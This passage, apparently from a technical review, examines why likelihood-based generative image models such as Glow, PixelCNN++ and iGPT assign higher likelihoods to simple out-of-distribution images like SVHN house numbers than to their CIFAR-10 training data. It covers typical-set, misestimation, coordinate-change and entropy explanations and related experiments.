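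Their first proposition extends this to any $\phi$ that gives the same value to genuinely different inputs. To build the troublesome outliers, they keep the distribution of $\phi(x)$ exactly as it is under $P$. Then, among inputs that share a value of $\phi$, they move some probability from one group to the rest. The result is a new distribution $Q\neq P$, but for every set $A$ of scores that a detector might flag,

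$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}(\phi(x)\in A)=\Pr_{x\sim P}(\phi(x)\in A).$$

The detector flags the same fraction of outliers as of in-distribution inputs, so it does no better than guessing, even when $P$ is known exactly. In a two-dimensional example, Zhang and colleagues take points from a standard Gaussian and rotate each one around the origin until it lies on a diagonal line. This changes the distribution of the points but not their log-densities under the Gaussian. The typicality test also fails on these points because it depends on the input only through its likelihood.

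The proposition does not favour either diagnosis, because it relies on outliers designed to defeat each particular detector, and the house-number images were not designed that way. It does imply that a detector can be good only against some family of outliers, so anyone claiming that one detector is better than another needs to specify which outliers the claim covers. The remaining dispute is over whether the family that matters includes outliers that the familiar distribution could itself produce.

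### If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. If house numbers really have a high likelihood under $P$, they belong to its support, and a large enough collection of CIFAR-10 images would contain some. Zhang and colleagues find the consequences of this hard to accept.

One consequence is that perfect detection becomes impossible (their second proposition). If the detector flags an input that both $P$ and $Q$ can produce, some familiar inputs cause false alarms, and if it does not, some outliers get through. This is correct, but the error can be tiny. Suppose the outlier is always a run of 100 heads. A detector that flags only that run will catch every outlier and raise a false alarm about once in three trillion attempts, which someone who holds the typical-set view can accept.

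Another consequence is that a wrong model can detect outliers better than the true distribution. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, the best possible score for separating $P$ from a known $Q$ is the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$. The likelihood $p(x)$ alone ignores where the outliers fall. So a model that learned

$$p_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{C}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

with $C$ chosen to make the total probability 1, would be wrong about the familiar data and would still rank inputs in the best possible order.

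Li and colleagues give a simple one-dimensional example in which a wrong model detects outliers better than the true one. The familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outliers follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. The true mean, 0, gives the familiar data their highest likelihood and detects outliers with an AUROC of 0.855. A wrong mean of −2 raises the AUROC to 0.921. The true model assigns a low anomaly score to an outlier near 0 and a high one to a familiar value of −2. Moving the mean to −2 corrects this order, because larger values in this example are always more likely to be outliers.

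To test the point on images, Zhang and colleagues needed a true distribution that they could evaluate. They used the distribution of a Glow model that its developers had trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution $P$. They drew 40,000 images from it and trained a second, smaller Glow on them for only 50 passes through the data. Celebrity faces from CelebA served as outliers. The two distributions overlap, since Glow gives every image a positive density.

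| Model used as detector | Bits per dimension on images drawn from $P$ | AUROC for CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|
| The true distribution (pretrained Glow) | 3.45 | 0.96 |
| Misestimated copy (smaller Glow, briefly trained) | 3.67 | 0.98 |

The copy gave lower likelihoods to both kinds of image, but the drop was larger for the faces, so the likelihoods of the two groups moved further apart. A gain of 0.02 on one pair of distributions illustrates the theorem but does not show how often such gains occur. Li and colleagues found something similar in a more practical setting. They modelled the features of an ImageNet classifier with Gaussians, then deliberately worsened the fit by pulling the covariance matrix towards the identity. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse.

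None of this refutes the typical-set hypothesis. When distributions overlap, the best model of the familiar data need not be the best detector, and two Gaussians are enough to show this. The argument would persuade only a reader who already doubts that the distributions of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs overlap.

### Other small sets that hold nearly all the probability

Zhang and colleagues also question why the typical set should separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. It is one of many sets that are small and hold nearly all the probability, the two properties usually cited to justify treating anything outside it as suspicious.

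Zhang and colleagues argue that excluding the run of 100 heads from the typical set for the 100 coin flips is as arbitrary as excluding one particular sequence with 75 heads. If the run of 100 heads replaces the sequence of 75 heads followed by 25 tails, the set stays the same size and its total probability rises slightly, because the run is $3^{25}$ times as likely as the sequence it replaces. By the usual justification, the run is now familiar and the other sequence is an outlier. The choice of that outlier is arbitrary because it is only one of $2.4\times10^{23}$ sequences with 75 heads that could have been replaced.

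The typical set differs from the alternatives only in that its members are all about equally likely. Zhang and colleagues see no reason why that property would be useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues had themselves noted that the typical set is not the smallest set with high probability, although it is similar in size.

The argument is persuasive against the typical set as a definition. Most people would still find 100 heads more suspicious than a jumbled sequence with 75, which may seem to count against the argument, but they are probably comparing the run with a plausible alternative, such as a coin with two heads. That alternative is an assumption about $Q$ and cannot be derived from the sequence's probability under $P$. The sequence that Zhang and colleagues removed, with all its heads at the front, would also look suspicious, even though it belonged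 to the typical set.

Detectors based on typicality catch many house numbers, and some authors have taken this as evidence for the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues have another explanation. If a model mistakenly gives house numbers unusually high likelihoods, a test that flags such likelihoods will catch them, whatever the true distribution is.

### How a nearly perfect model can prefer outliers

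In their own view, the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN are disjoint. They reason that no house number should appear among images drawn from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, however many one draws. If so, the true density at every house number is zero, the low-density rule with a perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and any model that gives house numbers a high likelihood is wrong.

The obvious difficulty is that these models generate good images and never generate house numbers. How could they be so wrong? Zhang and colleagues answer with a finite example. Let there be $10^6$ familiar items, each with a true probability of $10^{-6}$, and $10^4$ outliers, each with a true probability of zero. A model takes a total probability $\varepsilon$ away from the familiar items, in equal parts, and spreads it evenly over the outliers. Each outlier is then more likely than each familiar item if

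$$\frac{\varepsilon}{10^4}>\frac{1-\varepsilon}{10^6},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon>\frac{10^4}{10^6+10^4}\approx 0.0099.$$

So shifting 1% of the probability to the outliers is enough. Each outlier then has probability $0.01/10^4=10^{-6}$, and each familiar item has $0.99\times10^{-6}$. Every outlier therefore outranks every familiar item, and the AUROC is 0. The log-likelihood of a familiar item falls only from −13.8155 to about −13.8255. With 100 outliers instead of 10,000, a shift of 0.01% also gives an AUROC of 0, and the familiar log-likelihood falls only to −13.8156.

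Sampling would reveal a model that generates an outlier once in a hundred draws, but with real images the probability can be far smaller. In the 2018 measurements, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed about 7,340 bits to encode an average SVHN house-number image, while one trained on SVHN needed about 6,320. For a rough count, suppose there are $2^{6320}$ possible house-number images, all equally likely, and that the CIFAR-10 model gives each of them a probability of $2^{-7340}$. Their total probability under that model is then $2^{-1020}$, or about $10^{-307}$, so nobody would ever see the model generate one. If training moved all of that probability to the CIFAR-10 photographs, their likelihood would rise by far too little to measure.

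This is the strongest part of the case for misestimation, because it explains how a model can produce good samples and score well on held-out images yet still be misestimated. Maximum likelihood severely penalises a model for giving too little probability to real training images, but hardly penalises it for leaving a little probability elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues add that with limited data, this favours models that spread probability too widely. The example does not explain why the stray probability falls on house numbers in particular, which they attribute to the combination of the training objective and the networks' architecture.

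They also tested whether a better model can be trained. They trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST in the normal way, and then with an objective altered to raise the likelihood of clothes and lower that of MNIST digits. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Training of PixelCNN++ | Log-likelihood of unseen clothes | AUROC for MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −1550 | 0.097 |
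| With digits pushed down | −1562 | 1.000 |

The architecture can therefore represent a model that ranks the digits correctly while losing 12 units of log-likelihood over 784 pixels. Two models can fit the clothes almost equally well but rank the digits completely differently, so a good fit on familiar images is very little evidence of how a model will rank unfamiliar ones. This result doesn't show what the true distribution looks like, and it doesn't provide a way to detect unknown outliers, because the model needed the digits during training.

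Zhang and colleagues admit that the premise of disjoint supports is "untestable". CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, too few to distinguish an impossible event from one with a probability of $10^{-100}$. They therefore conclude only that misestimation is the more plausible explanation, because the alternative requires that the CIFAR-10 distribution could produce images of house numbers.

Kamkari and colleagues agree that the supports are probably disjoint, but they reject poor fit as the cause. They reason that even a poorly fitted model should assign higher likelihood to its own samples than to the outliers, and they found models that do not. The model in the finite example does not either, since it generates a familiar item in 99 draws out of 100 and every familiar item scores below every outlier. Kamkari and colleagues themselves write that a good model can depart from the true distribution in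 a region of very small volume, so the disagreement seems to be largely about whether such a departure counts as poor fit. They attribute the small volume to the low intrinsic dimension of simple images.

The result on generated samples also suggests that the original 2019 conjecture and the misestimation view are compatible. The model's distribution has high-density regions that its samples almost never fall in, as Nalisnick and colleagues supposed, but this does not establish that the true distribution has them too.

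### Densities depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a different argument against the low-density rule. They start from the plausible principle that an ideal detector should flag the same things after the data is rewritten in another form without losing information. Density does not satisfy this principle. By the change-of-variables formula that flows rely on, an invertible change of coordinates lowers the density where it stretches the space and raises it where it compresses the space.

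For example, let a quantity $x$ between 0 and 1 have the density $2x$. The value 0.9 then has nine times the density of 0.1. If we record $x^2$ instead, the density is the same everywhere, so the low-density rule cannot distinguish any value from the others. If we record $x^4$, the density at the point that corresponds to $x$ is $2x/(4x^3)=1/(2x^2)$, so the value 0.1 now has 81 times the density of 0.9. The events and their probabilities are the same in all three cases.

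Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is nearly complete. For a distribution with positive density throughout a convex region, and for almost any scores one might wish to assign, there is a continuous change of coordinates that turns those scores into the densities. The construction only has to alter one coordinate:

$$z_D=\int_0^{x_D}\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt,$$

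where $s$ is the desired score. The stretching at each point is then $p/s$, and dividing $p$ by it leaves $s$. In two or more dimensions they can even exchange the densities of a chosen familiar point and a chosen outlier while the overall distribution remains exactly the same. A typicality test is no safer, because the entropy does not change either.

They also built a picture that shows the problem in plain pixel values. Nearly all of its pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels look like the outliers. But the shades of black fill a thousand times as much of the colour space as white, so black and white have the same density. The low-density rule therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, which a viewer can hardly tell from the black ones.

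Camera settings, image processing and shrinking all affect pixel values, and Le Lan and Dinh argue that no one chose these values to make density a measure of familiarity. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that the density $p$ of the familiar data is the best possible score if the outliers are spread uniformly. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson ratio $p/q$, which ranks inputs in the same order as $p$ when the outlier density $q$ is constant. But outliers that are uniform in one set of coordinates are not uniform in another, so the choice of coordinates amounts to a guess about the outliers. A ratio of two densities avoids this problem because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

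Zhang and colleagues reply that the theorem does not apply to inputs outside the support of the true distribution, because a density of zero remains zero however much an invertible map stretches or compresses the space. If house numbers have zero density under the true distribution, no change of coordinates can give them a higher density than the photographs.

Le Lan and Dinh responded in the 2021 journal version of their paper. They assume that the density is positive everywhere, and they argue that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images justifies this, since a Gaussian gives some density to every point. They also advise some scepticism about intuitions in high-dimensional space, because intuition does so badly with the Gaussian shell. Their argument is mathematically correct. But if the noise is slight and the house numbers are far from every photograph, the density it gives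 them is tiny, and only an extreme change of coordinates could make it higher than the density of the photographs. The theorem permits changes that extreme, but the proof does not show whether the pixel format of real images involves one.

The argument shows that an accurate density model does not by itself guarantee detection, at least when outliers are possible under $P$. It does not explain the inversion in trained models, which all used the same kind of pixel values for both datasets.

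### Two divergences and two entropies

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer a more direct way to compare the explanations. They start from the relation behind maximum-likelihood training, which ties the average log-likelihood of the familiar data to their entropy and their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta(x)]=-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

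The same relation holds for the outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)]=-H(Q)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the average advantage of familiar inputs:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P).$$

The low-density rule requires $\Delta$ to be positive. Divergence of the outliers from the model raises $\Delta$, and poor fit to the familiar data lowers it. The entropies carry equal weight, although they don't measure how unfamiliar an outlier is. Varied familiar data, with a high $H(P)$, receive a low likelihood from any model because the probability is spread over many possibilities. Outliers that vary little, with a low $H(Q)$, can then receive a higher likelihood than the familiar data.

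In the coin example, this happens under a perfect model. If the outlier is always the run of 100 heads, then $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)=0$ and $H(Q)=0$, while $H(P)=81.1$ bits and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=41.5$ bits. The sum is $\Delta=-39.6$ bits, which is again the factor of $3^{25}$.

Outliers can have higher log-likelihoods than familiar inputs on average without having the higher value in most pairwise comparisons, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound. Let $Z$ be the log-likelihood of a random outlier minus that of a random familiar input, with a positive mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Chebyshev's inequality gives $\Pr(Z>0)\ge 1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. If the mean is three times the standard deviation, the outlier has the higher likelihood in at least eight of nine comparisons.

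Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem present this as a reason why even a perfect model could fail, since CIFAR-10 is visibly more varied than SVHN. But they assume that the two distributions share a support. They note that if the supports are disjoint and the model is perfect, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$ is infinite and the log-likelihood of the outliers goes to minus infinity. Measured log-likelihoods are finite, so they grant that poor fit may be part of the problem.

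The decomposition reduces the dispute to one quantity, the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ of house numbers from the true CIFAR-10 distribution. A perfect model would assign house numbers a higher average log-likelihood if this divergence is smaller than the difference in entropy. If it is larger, or infinite, a perfect model would not, and misestimation is to blame.

Measurements of trained models cannot determine this number, as the 2018 figures for Glow show. In bits per value, $\Delta$ was −1.075. The Glow trained on SVHN scored 2.057 on house numbers, so their entropy is at most about that. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 scored 2.389 on the same images, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$ is at least about 0.33. Entropy and poor fit to CIFAR-10 must therefore together account for at least 1.4. The full-sized Glow's better score on CIFAR-10 shows that poor fit contributes at least 0.11,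 but nobody knows how the rest divides. More importantly, 0.33 is a lower bound on the divergence from the model, and the divergence from the true distribution could be similar or infinite.

Kim and Yoon tried to isolate the effect of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to the house numbers. They prove that the noise raises a lower bound on $\Delta$ because it raises $H(Q)$. In their experiments with Glow, the AUROC rose from near zero to almost 1 once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded about 0.01. The entropy account predicts this trend, but the experiment is consistent with both diagnoses, because noise also raises $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$ by making the house numbers less like anything the model has learned. Kim and Yoon say they cannot control that term.

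### The diagnoses that recent papers adopt

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly treat the failure as a property of likelihood rather than of the model. *SCOPED* (2025), which introduces a detector based on diffusion models, explains that a point of high density can be atypical if it lies off the Gaussian shell. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on brain recordings, briefly gives the same explanation when introducing its typicality baseline. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk also call the limitation inherent, although they report the objection of Zhang and colleagues. Their detector avoids the question by testing whether the latent vector to which the flow maps an input looks like Gaussian noise.

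Kim and Yoon adopt the entropy account. They also list Zhang and colleagues among those who showed that the paradox can arise under a perfect model. Zhang and colleagues did derive this for overlapping supports, but they did so to argue that overlap is implausible, and they blame the model for the paradox.

Other researchers tend to blame the space in which the model works. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* hypothesizes that density fails specifically on pixels and works better on learned representations. Li and colleagues go further and deny that generative models are a principled solution. They report that a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, can still fail catastrophically at detection, and found no strong association between how well a generative model fits its data and how well it detects outliers.

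## Experiments on why the error favours simple images

Misestimation explains how a model can give some outliers too high a likelihood, but not why the errors mostly favour simple images, since a badly estimated model could err in any direction. Images of house numbers, handwritten digits and plain grey squares contain less detail than the photographs or pictures of clothes in the training data, and receive higher likelihoods. Researchers have proposed several causes and tested some of them by altering the images, the networks or the training.

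### Pixel variance

An early proposal attributed the error to the spread of pixel values. Nalisnick and colleagues worked out this explanation for their constant-volume Glow, which still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, although only the latent term of its log-likelihood, $\log p_z(f(x))$, could differ between images.

Their method approximates the log-likelihood near a point $x_0$ by its value, slope and curvature there. If $x_0$ is the mean of both data sets, the slope averages out, and the average advantage of the outliers $Q$ over the familiar data $P$ is

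$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta(x)]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\{\nabla^2\log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q-\Sigma_P)\},$$

where $\Sigma_Q$ and $\Sigma_P$ are the covariance matrices and the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the diagonal entries. Around a peak the log-likelihood curves downwards, so a data set that spreads further from the peak loses more. For a constant-volume Glow with a standard Gaussian latent distribution, and with all covariances between different pixel values set to zero, the advantage of SVHN becomes

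$$\tfrac12\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right].$$

The three numbers are how much the variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN in each colour channel, summed over all pixel positions. The $\alpha$s depend on the network's weights, but their squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are.

This fits the small effect of averaging several Glows, and the higher likelihoods that the ImageNet Glow gave to less varied data sets. When Nalisnick and colleagues moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose. But the derivation makes large simplifications. It ignores correlations between pixels, which are strong in images, and considers only how each latent value depends on the input at its own position, although the shifts in a flow also depend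 on other pixels.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) tested the variance explanation directly in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*. They added slight Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The noise raised the pixel variance of SVHN from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10. If low variance explained SVHN's higher scores, the noisy images should still have scored above CIFAR-10, but they scored below it. The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but a rise of 0.00004 fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels. On either reading, SVHN remains less varied than CIFAR-10, so its lower pixel variance cannot explain why it scores higher without the noise.

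Curvature may still matter if the calculation includes correlations between pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 0.05 but are so strongly correlated that their difference has a variance of only 0.0001. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.00004 to each pixel raises each pixel's variance by less than 0.1%, but it raises the variance of the difference by 80%. A likelihood that depends on how closely neighbouring pixels match would therefore be very sensitive to this noise.

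### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found this dependence when they examined the individual layers of flows. In a coupling layer, the kind that copies part of its input, $x_{\text{id}}$, and uses it to shift and scale the rest, the changed part becomes

$$y_{\text{change}}=\big(x_{\text{change}}+t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\odot\exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big).$$

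A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the log-scale $s$, and $\odot$ multiplies value by value. Training favours large scales because they raise the volume term. But a large scale also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and large latent values are unlikely under a Gaussian. A large scale therefore raises the likelihood only where $-t$ is close to $x_{\text{change}}$, which means that the network accurately predicts the changed pixels from the copied ones.

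If the prediction error halves, the layer can double the scale, which adds one bit per value to the log-likelihood. Errors about half as large on house numbers as on photographs would therefore explain SVHN's advantage of 1.075 bits per value, if this were its only source. Similar reasoning applies to a constant-volume flow, although it cannot raise the scale. A more accurate prediction leaves a smaller remainder, so the latent vector is closer to zero, where the Gaussian is densest.

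Standard flows copy pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every changed pixel has copied neighbours. In a small RealNVP trained only on the clothes in FashionMNIST, the network predicted the missing pixels of MNIST digits as well as those of clothes. The scales were largest in backgrounds and other uniform patches, where the neighbours of a black pixel are also black.

Kirichenko and colleagues then removed the neighbouring pixels by making each layer predict one half of the image, top or bottom, from the other half. The first layer did this poorly, as expected, but the second and third layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. Training on clothes doesn't teach a network to predict the top of a digit from its bottom, so they concluded that the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decodes it. They call this co-adaptation.

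Two changes to the architecture made both shortcuts harder to use. One divides the image into quadrants and passes information from each quadrant through several layers before it can help predict that quadrant. With this change, a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST assigned higher likelihoods to clothes than to digits on average. A RealNVP trained on CelebA still assigned slightly higher likelihoods to SVHN than to the faces, but the gap was smaller than before.

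The other change forces the network inside each layer to compress its internal signal to $l$ numbers, so that it can no longer copy the neighbouring pixels to its output. On FashionMNIST, a smaller $l$ lowered the likelihood of digits and left that of clothes unchanged. With $l=10$ or $l=50$, clothes scored much higher than digits. On CelebA, the gap again narrowed but did not close. These experiments are good evidence that local prediction contributes to the inversion, because blocking it moved the likelihoods in the expected direction. The remaining gap on faces means either that the flows found other ways to predict pixels or that something else contributes too.

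A flow does learn what its training images depict. Kirichenko and colleagues encoded images with a RealNVP trained on CelebA, then put random values in the part of each latent vector that corresponds to a central square of 10×10 pixels. When they ran the flow backwards, a face appeared in the square, even in images from SVHN and CIFAR-10, while the surroundings stayed almost the same. What the flow has learned about faces evidently adds less to the likelihood than a smooth image gains from being easy to predict.

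They also trained RealNVP on representations from EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, instead of on pixels. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 6% to 73%, and it exceeded 99.9% for each of the other five pairs among CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. Each representation has 1,792 values, more than half the number of pixel values in an image, so the large number of dimensions does not explain the failure on pixels.

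### Features that all photographs share

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, measured how much of Glow's ranking of images comes from such local detail. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the images in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order reverses the other.

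They cut each image into sixteen patches of 8×8 pixels, trained a small Glow to score each patch separately, and added up the scores. The totals ranked the images almost exactly as a full Glow did, with a correlation above 0.95. A much cruder score, based only on how far each pixel differs from the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood and how common such differences are, still had a correlation above 0.83 with the full Glow. Neither score can represent the overall shape of a truck or a horse, so shape can have little effect on the full Glow's ranking.

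Another experiment separated an image's content from its texture. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The mixed image showed the object from the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation below 0.05 with the likelihood of that image and above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes.

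The training data also had surprisingly little effect on the ranking. Glows trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and web pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images ranked images in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. The Glow trained on web pictures encoded CIFAR-10 images at 3.41 bits per value, and a Glow trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 encoded them at 3.40. Training on CIFAR-10 therefore saved about 0.01 bits per value, a hundredth of SVHN's advantage.

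Glow processes an image at three increasingly coarse scales, each of which adds a term to the log-likelihood. The first two scales account for most of the variation in log-likelihood between images. When models trained on different data sets ranked images by the third scale's term alone, their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood. When Schirrmeister and colleagues swapped the third-scale codes of a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image and inverted the flow, the objects in the images swapped too. Glow thus encodes the object in the part of its latent vector that affects the likelihood least.

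They blame convolution for much of this. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood, using the same weights everywhere in the image, which makes local patterns easy to learn. In a fully connected layer, every output can depend on every input. When they built a Glow from fully connected layers and trained it on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for MNIST digits rose from 15% to 81%, but the score on FashionMNIST itself worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per value.

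Making Glow fully connected also lowered the correlation between the likelihoods from models trained on FashionMNIST and on MNIST, from 0.85 to −0.2. So the preference for digits depends on the architecture. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from removing convolution, because the fully connected version also had a quarter as many blocks per scale, some with fixed random weights, and modelled the clothes far less well.

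### Training against chosen outliers

Another possible cause is that these networks cannot represent the difference between the data sets. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to maximise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\in D}\log p(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{\substack{x\in D'\\ \log p(x)>c}}\log p(x),$$

where $D$ contains $N$ familiar images, $D'$ contains the outliers, and $N'$ is the number of outliers whose log-likelihood still exceeds a threshold $c$. The first term raises the likelihood of familiar images, and the second lowers that of outliers until they fall below the threshold.

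The flow separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and FashionMNIST from MNIST, whichever set in each pair was familiar, and the likelihood of familiar images stayed high. The network therefore has enough capacity to rank familiar images above outliers, as Zhang and colleagues also found for PixelCNN++. But the separation did not extend to outliers that were not used in training. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 against CelebA gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and one trained against SVHN did the same for CelebA.

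More varied outliers gave better results. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 Glow to give each web picture a lower likelihood than a second Glow trained on web pictures does. They compared this with the margin loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used for outlier exposure. The AUROCs below use only the likelihood from the CIFAR-10 Glow. LSUN is a dataset of scene photographs.

| Outliers in the test | No training against outliers | Margin loss | Loss of Schirrmeister and colleagues |
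|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.8% | 84.2% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 72.3% | 84.9% |
| LSUN | 69.3% | 82.0% | 94.9% |

Web pictures have much the same local texture as CIFAR-10 photographs, so a network has to use other features, such as the objects, to tell them apart. This probably explains why the result carried over to house numbers. By contrast, a flow trained only against house numbers can succeed by detecting a feature specific to them.

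Ordinary training creates no such pressure. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any model with a bounded density, and any finite set of images outside the training data, another density matches the model's at every training image and is arbitrarily high at the other images. Both score equally well on the training objective, so the objective does not determine the density of outliers. The architecture and the training procedure determine which solution training finds.

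### The same preference in other kinds of network

Kirichenko and colleagues studied only flows with coupling layers, but other models also assign high likelihood to simple images. In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) trained five flow architectures on CIFAR-10, including two without coupling layers, iResNet and ResFlow. They made CIFAR-10 images simpler by averaging blocks of pixels, or more complex by adding noise, and measured the complexity $C(x)$ as the length of the compressed JPEG2000 file divided by the number of pixel values.

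In all five flows, simpler images had shorter latent vectors, which means a higher latent density. In the three whose volume term can vary, that term rose too. Osada and colleagues connect the two effects with an inequality:

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{L^2}\,\big(1-\Pr(B)\big)\le C_1\,e^{C(x)}.$$

Here $B$ is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the image's latent vector, $\Pr(B)$ is its probability under the latent distribution, $L$ limits how strongly the flow stretches distances nearby, and $C_1$ is a constant. As the complexity falls, the right-hand side shrinks, so $\Pr(B)$ or $L$ must grow. A larger $\Pr(B)$ places the latent vector in a denser region, and a larger $L$ allows a larger volume term. They derive a version of the inequality for Gaussian images with independent pixels, but the general form is a hypothesis based on their experiments.

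Lu and colleagues looked for the preference in a wider range of networks, including some that nobody designed to estimate density. They treat the density as something one constructs from a trained network, and they use two constructions. For models that predict an image one piece at a time, they add up the log-probabilities of the predictions. For a network $f$ that maps an image to a vector, they use

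$$\log\hat p(x)=\log p_0(f(x))+\sum_i\log\sigma_i\big(J_f(x)\big),$$

where $p_0$ is a simple reference density, usually a Gaussian, and the $\sigma_i$ are the nonzero singular values of the Jacobian $J_f$, the factors by which $f$ stretches small changes to the image in different directions. For a flow, this is the exact log-likelihood. For other networks it is only a score that resembles a density, because nothing guarantees that it corresponds to a total probability of 1. The diffusion model in the study uses its own likelihood, from its interpretation as a continuous flow.

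Lu and colleagues tested Glow, PixelCNN++, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, and two networks that learn image representations without labels, I-JEPA and DINOv2. They also tested iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. They compared each model's ranking of the CIFAR-10 test images with two measures of simplicity, a short JPEG file and a small average difference between adjacent grey values. A positive Spearman correlation means that simpler images score higher.

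| Model | Correlation with JPEG simplicity | Correlation with smoothness | Correlation with iGPT's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 | – |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

iGPT is a transformer, so it uses attention instead of convolution, yet its likelihood favours simple images about as strongly as the diffusion model's does. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the preference, though it may still contribute to it in Glow.

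Many CIFAR-10 images are fairly simple, so the models might have learned the preference from them. To test this, Lu and colleagues took the 10% of training images with the lowest likelihood under each model, which are also visually the most complex, and retrained the model from scratch on only those images. They also retrained each model on the single image with the lowest likelihood, which was the same image out of the 50,000 in the training set for all three models they retrained. As a control, they scored the test images with untrained networks that had random weights. The table gives the correlation between each network's ranking of the test images and that of the normally trained model, at two points in the training.

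| Model | Most complex 10% | One image | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.80 and 0.94 | 0.96 and 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Glow | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.89 and 0.84 | 0.48 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91 and 0.98 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.02 |

After training on one cluttered picture, iGPT still gave the highest likelihoods to smooth, simple ones, in almost the same order as after training on all 50,000. The preference therefore does not require simple training images. A plausible reason is that even a cluttered picture contains many neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and a network that has learned this regularity will predict smooth pictures even better. The experiment does not test this explanation directly, and Lu and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

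Comparing untrained and trained models separates the effect of the architecture from that of training. Untrained iGPT and PixelCNN++ models show no preference for simple images but develop one during training. An untrained Glow already ranks images in partly the same order as a trained one, and training strengthens this tendency.

PixelCNN++ was an exception when trained on one image. Its ranking then depended more on resemblance to that image, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the image's colour and texture.

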